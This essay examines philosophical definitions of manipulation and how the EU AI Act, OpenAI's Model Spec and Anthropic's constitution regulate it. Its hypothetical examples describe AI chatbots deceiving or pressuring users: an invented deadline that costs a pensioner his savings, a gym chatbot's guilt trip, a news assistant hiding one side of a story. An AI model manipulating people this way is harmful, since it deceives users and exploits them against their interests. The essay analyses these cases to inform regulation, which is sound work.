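Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she connects the word with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses. No single feature on her list is necessary or sufficient for an influence to be manipulative.

An example from Joel Rudinow suggests why someone might give up on defining manipulation. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to a hospital and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. She can see that he is pretending, but the hospital's rules require her to grant the officer's request. The man seems to have manipulated both of them, yet the psychiatrist believes nothing false and reasons correctly about what the rules require.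 A definition based on bad reasoning would therefore exclude her, while one that covers everyone who uses a rule to get his way would be too broad, since it would include most lawyers.

Cohen's 2025 book develops this approach. He thinks that when we see an influence as manipulation, we see it as operating a person like a mechanism. How well this metaphor fits depends on features such as whether the influencer exploits a psychological vulnerability, whether the influence is hidden or has unwanted effects, and how far it departs from what people expect in the situation. Influences therefore lie on a continuum with no sharp boundary. In one of Cohen's examples, a manufacturer adds an inert white pigment to toothpaste only so that people will associate the toothpaste with white teeth. Few buyers notice the association, but it does them little harm and is quite normal. On a cluster view, we can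 call the pigment somewhat manipulative, and there may be no further fact about whether it is manipulation.

A regulator still has to decide whether to fine the manufacturer. It can do so without a natural boundary, just as we set speed limits even though there is no exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous. But speed is a single quantity, and two judges could agree about how hidden, unwelcome and unusual an influence was and still disagree about whether it was manipulative, because they weighted those features differently. Cohen also thinks manipulation isn't even typically bad. If he is right, a ban on manipulation as such would cover the tenant in his example, who gives a grumpy landlord a big smile to stay on his good side, so lawmakers would have to ban something narrower.

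Anne Barnhill suggested in 2022 that for many practical purposes we should identify the "specific feature(s)" that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is problematic. In the toothpaste case, the feature is the suggestion that the pigment cleans teeth. We can discuss, without using the word "manipulation", whether companies should be allowed to make such suggestions. This is good advice when one feature causes the problem, but it is less helpful when each feature is harmless on its own. For example, a chatbot may be friendly, remember that a user is lonely and offer her a paid subscription, and we might object only when it does all three at once.

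Another way to avoid the definition is to describe acceptable influence. Keith Dowding, a political theorist, proposes conditions for democratic persuasion that prohibit appeals to reasons the speaker does not accept or emotions he does not share. Gorin's doubting candidate who quotes Scripture breaks the first condition. An atheist who reminds a Christian friend that her faith recommends forgiveness also breaks it, though he may be helping her think clearly about her own commitments.

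### Is there a separate wrong to ban?

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that we can answer the important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. On her Reductive View, manipulators wrong people only by infringing rights other than a right not to be manipulated. The estate agent who invents a rival couple might infringe the buyer's right not to be deceived about a sale. A salesman who refuses to leave a woman's house might infringe her right to decide who stays there. If every wrongful case is like this, lawmakers could protect people from manipulation by enforcing laws against fraud, trespass, harassment and misuse of personal data, and filling any gaps in them.

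This view would appeal to someone drafting a law, because most of those rights have a long legal history. But some cases are hard to explain as violations of a right. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty about a harmless plan, he tells no lies and takes nothing from her. Gibert could say that Irving has not wronged Tonya, or that she has a right against that kind of pressure, though the second answer needs independent grounds for the right.

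Renzo has criticised Gibert's view, which conflicts with his own claim that exploiting someone's agency is a special kind of wrong. When Al tricks Bianca into killing Clint, Gibert can point to Bianca's right not to be deceived and Clint's right to life. Renzo can accept both and still say that Al wronged Bianca further by using her conscience for his own ends.

It is hard to tell which of them is right here, because Bianca is deceived and her conscience is exploited at the same time. The disagreement matters more for a law on AI. If Renzo is right, a system could wrong its users while respecting every right the law already recognises, which would be a reason to create a new right.

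### Sunstein's approximate definition

Sunstein proposes such a right in his 2025 book, where he applies it to artificial intelligence, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and "sludge", which means making something needlessly hard to do in order to discourage people. A gym uses sludge if it lets you join online but makes you cancel by letter. Sunstein intends this to be a legal right as well as a moral one, but only against certain forms of manipulation.

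According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein argues that lawmakers need only an approximate definition of manipulation that picks out the forms governments should regulate. A theory of manipulation has to explain cases such as courtship, nagging and Don Draper's slide projector pitch in *Mad Men*. A law can ignore these cases because they don't warrant police investigation, and its definition has to be reliable only for the conduct it prohibits.

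The argument is convincing but incomplete, because "approximate" can describe two different defects. A definition can leave out some manipulation, which is tolerable because other laws and ordinary disapproval can deal with what it misses. It can also be unclear about what it includes, which is worse because companies cannot tell in advance what will get them fined. Sunstein's word "sufficiently" is unclear in this way, and he would need to add specific examples or thresholds before a court could use it fairly.

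A list of prohibited practices avoids that defect. According to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026), the European Union plans to blacklist ten manipulative designs used by websites. An inspector doesn't need a theory of rational agency to check whether a website uses one of them. But designers can invent manipulative designs that aren't on the list, and an AI system that tries out thousands of messages may find one that nobody has thought of listing. Lawmakers therefore often combine a list with a general clause.

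### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page presents as the first legal framework on AI, combines the two. Article 5 has prohibited several practices outright since February 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes amendments that members approved in June 2026. They simplified the law for companies, kept its main provisions and added a ban on "nudifier" apps. EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps comes into force* (2026) reports that this ban took effect on 2 December and covers systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate content without consent. To enforce it, investigators do not have to decide what counts as subverting someone's reason, though they may have trouble proving what an app did.

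The general clause on manipulation is much harder to apply. For a practice to fall under it, four things must be true:

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
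4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition doesn't define "manipulative", so the ban's meaning depends mostly on the words "informed decision" in the second. They suggest a procedural standard, since a person can make an informed decision to do something foolish. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the law, refers to techniques that "subvert or impair" people's autonomy, decision-making or free choice. This wording is very close to Lawrence Stern's 1974 formula, and it raises the same question about what unimpaired decision-making is.

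Suppose an investment chatbot falsely tells a confused pensioner that an offer ends tonight, and he transfers his life savings to a worthless fund. This seems to meet all four conditions. The chatbot deceived him about a fact that mattered to his decision, he would otherwise have waited, and he lost his savings. A neighbouring clause, which prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, may also apply.

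Suppose a man tries to cancel his gym membership, and the gym's chatbot reminds him that he joined because he promised his daughter he would get fit, which he had told it earlier. He feels guilty and stays, at 30 euros a month. Everything the chatbot told him was true and somewhat relevant, and he knew what it was doing. Someone who thinks guilt distorted his decision will say he was less able to make an informed decision, while someone who thinks he ought to keep his promise may say he was better able to make one.

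The authorities would probably never reach that question, because 30 euros is not significant harm. If he keeps paying for three years without going, he loses 1,080 euros, and the recital allows for harm that accumulates over time. Whether that is significant presumably depends on how much money he has. The harm condition excludes from the ban many cases in which people would disagree about good reasoning. It also excludes a good deal of manipulation, since people can be manipulated without being harmed. An assistant that changes someone's values would not be banned unless the change led to a harmful decision.

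The law is less demanding about intention. Under the phrase "objective or effect", an effect can be enough, and under the recital nobody needs to have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" in the first condition seems to require that someone chose the technique for its manipulative character, which is hard to apply to systems that discover techniques by trial and error. The European Commission reads the clause broadly in its 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices, so that it can apply to a system that learned to manipulate although its developers did not want it to. The philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are more divided. Some say that such a system manipulates people only in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like". The broad reading makes more sense for a regulator who cares about the pensioner's savings.

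The law does not always require concealment either, since it covers people who are aware of a technique but cannot resist it. The guidelines distinguish this from lawful persuasion, which can appeal to emotion as well as reason if it is transparent and leaves people free to evaluate what they hear. The recital also exempts common and "legitimate" commercial practices such as lawful advertising. Here too, the drafters left others to interpret "legitimate".

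National authorities make the first official decision, and can impose fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so judges ultimately decide what the clause means. But company lawyers will make most decisions before an authority or court is involved. They will have to guess how a judge would rule, which will be easier in the pensioner's case than in the gym's.

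### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers' rules for their own models apply to much more conduct, because they do not require harm to have occurred. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. It includes a commitment that they may not be used for purposes such as "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", damaging human autonomy or eroding civic participation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the version of 29 October 2026 and reports that OpenAI did not change its "red line principles", which include this commitment.

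The commitment mentions neither harm nor concealment. "Used for" suggests that someone intends the manipulation, so the commitment fits a propaganda campaign better than a model that starts flattering users without anyone intending it. It is also unclear whether "targeted or scaled" applies only to exclusion or to manipulation too. If it applies to both, a single guilt trip by the gym's chatbot might not count, but the same guilt trip repeated with a hundred thousand members would.

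The October version adds more about how a model should treat the person it is talking to. One of its five organising values is to facilitate human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Under a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how the person would react to "relevant information", to consequences they have missed, or to a chance to think more carefully. If someone wants to send an angry email, for instance, the model can point out that they might later regret it.

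This is idealised endorsement, the standard in Wood's definition, but OpenAI uses it more modestly. The model is supposed to help the user reflect, without treating its prediction of his eventual decision as one he has already made. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for that person's. This approach avoids some of the trouble with ideal reflection, since nobody has to work out where the user's reflection would end, and he can still send the email after thinking it over.

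The model still has to choose what to mention. It could tell the man at the gym about his promise to his daughter, how rarely he has gone, or the cheaper gym next door. All three are relevant. He makes the final decision, but the model's choice influences what he considers and may determine what he does.

The case is harder still because the gym deploys the chatbot. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers such as the gym direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says that models should help users make their "own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda". But every business has an agenda, including a gym that wants to keep its members. We again need the distinction between persuasion and manipulation to say when that agenda leads the model to act against its customers' interests.

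OpenAI is wary of making such judgements. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models follow a chain of command partly because training them to obey or refuse based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would put the company "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That worry is reasonable, since many people around the world use OpenAI's products, but the company cannot avoid the position altogether. When its staff train a model to treat one consideration as relevant and another as a distraction, they rely on some view of what people have reason to care about, even if they never write it down.

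Examples could show how to make these judgements without a definition, much as past cases guide a court. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are too easy to provide this guidance, because several considerations point to the same answer. The angry email is too easy in this way, since most people agree that it is worth pausing before sending one. An example like the gym would reveal more about how OpenAI wants its models to decide. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement where their instructions are silent, which makes the choice of examples more important. The rules also describe an aim, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

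### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies even more openly on the model's judgement. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants them to have. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the document a crucial part of training and stresses that it explains the company's intentions and the reasons for them. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's focus on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action.

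Explaining the reasons for a rule can help with cases that its drafters did not foresee. A model that has learned only not to invent deadlines may invent a rival buyer instead, while one that has also learned why invented deadlines are objectionable should avoid both. But the system whose influence is in question has to apply the explanation itself, usually within seconds and with nobody checking. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document.

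Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, object that the constitution leaves its ethical terms undefined, and recommend anchoring them in human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This resembles Gibert's strategy of tracing the wrong of manipulation to other rights. Using human rights law would usefully give outsiders a public text to hold the company to, but it would do little to settle doubtful cases. For example, the Universal Declaration protects freedom of thought, but it doesn't specify whether a true but unwelcome reminder to a gym member interferes with that freedom.

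### Would you be willing to say what you are doing?

A simpler test, which a person or a model can apply without legal training, is whether the influencer would willingly reveal the method to the person being influenced. The investment chatbot fails because it cannot tell the pensioner that it made up the deadline and still expect him to hurry. A news assistant that hides one side of a story would also have trouble explaining what it did. The test needs no account of good reasoning, since it treats the influencer's reluctance as evidence that the other person would object.

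This willingness test differs slightly from Breakey's sunlight test, which is whether a method would still work if the target understood it. Someone may be willing to disclose a method that would stop working once disclosed, or ashamed of one that would work just as well if the target knew about it. The sunlight test is harder to cheat because it does not depend on the influencer's conscience. A shameless salesman passes the willingness test with methods that would embarrass anyone else, and a model's willingness to disclose depends on how its developers trained it.

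People may also be reluctant to disclose an innocent influence. Cohen's tenant would not want to tell his landlord, "I am smiling because you are always grouchy and I need you on my side." Saying so would be rude, but the smile is harmless. Reluctance to disclose an influence is therefore a reason to examine it more closely, but it doesn't prove that the influence is manipulative.

The more serious problem is manipulation that was never hidden. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden and her co-authors regard this as manipulation. The doctor has nothing to reveal, because the method works only if the patient knows the doctor will be upset.

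The gym's chatbot could pass in the same way. It might tell the man that it is mentioning his daughter because guilt makes people less likely to cancel, and he might still feel guilty. We could strengthen the test by asking whether he would accept the method once he knew about it, rather than whether the gym would admit to it. The doctor would fail this test too, if the patient resents having to protect his doctor's feelings. But the man may resent the reminder only because it is true. To decide whether his objection counts, we would have to know whether his promise to his daughter was a good reason to stay.
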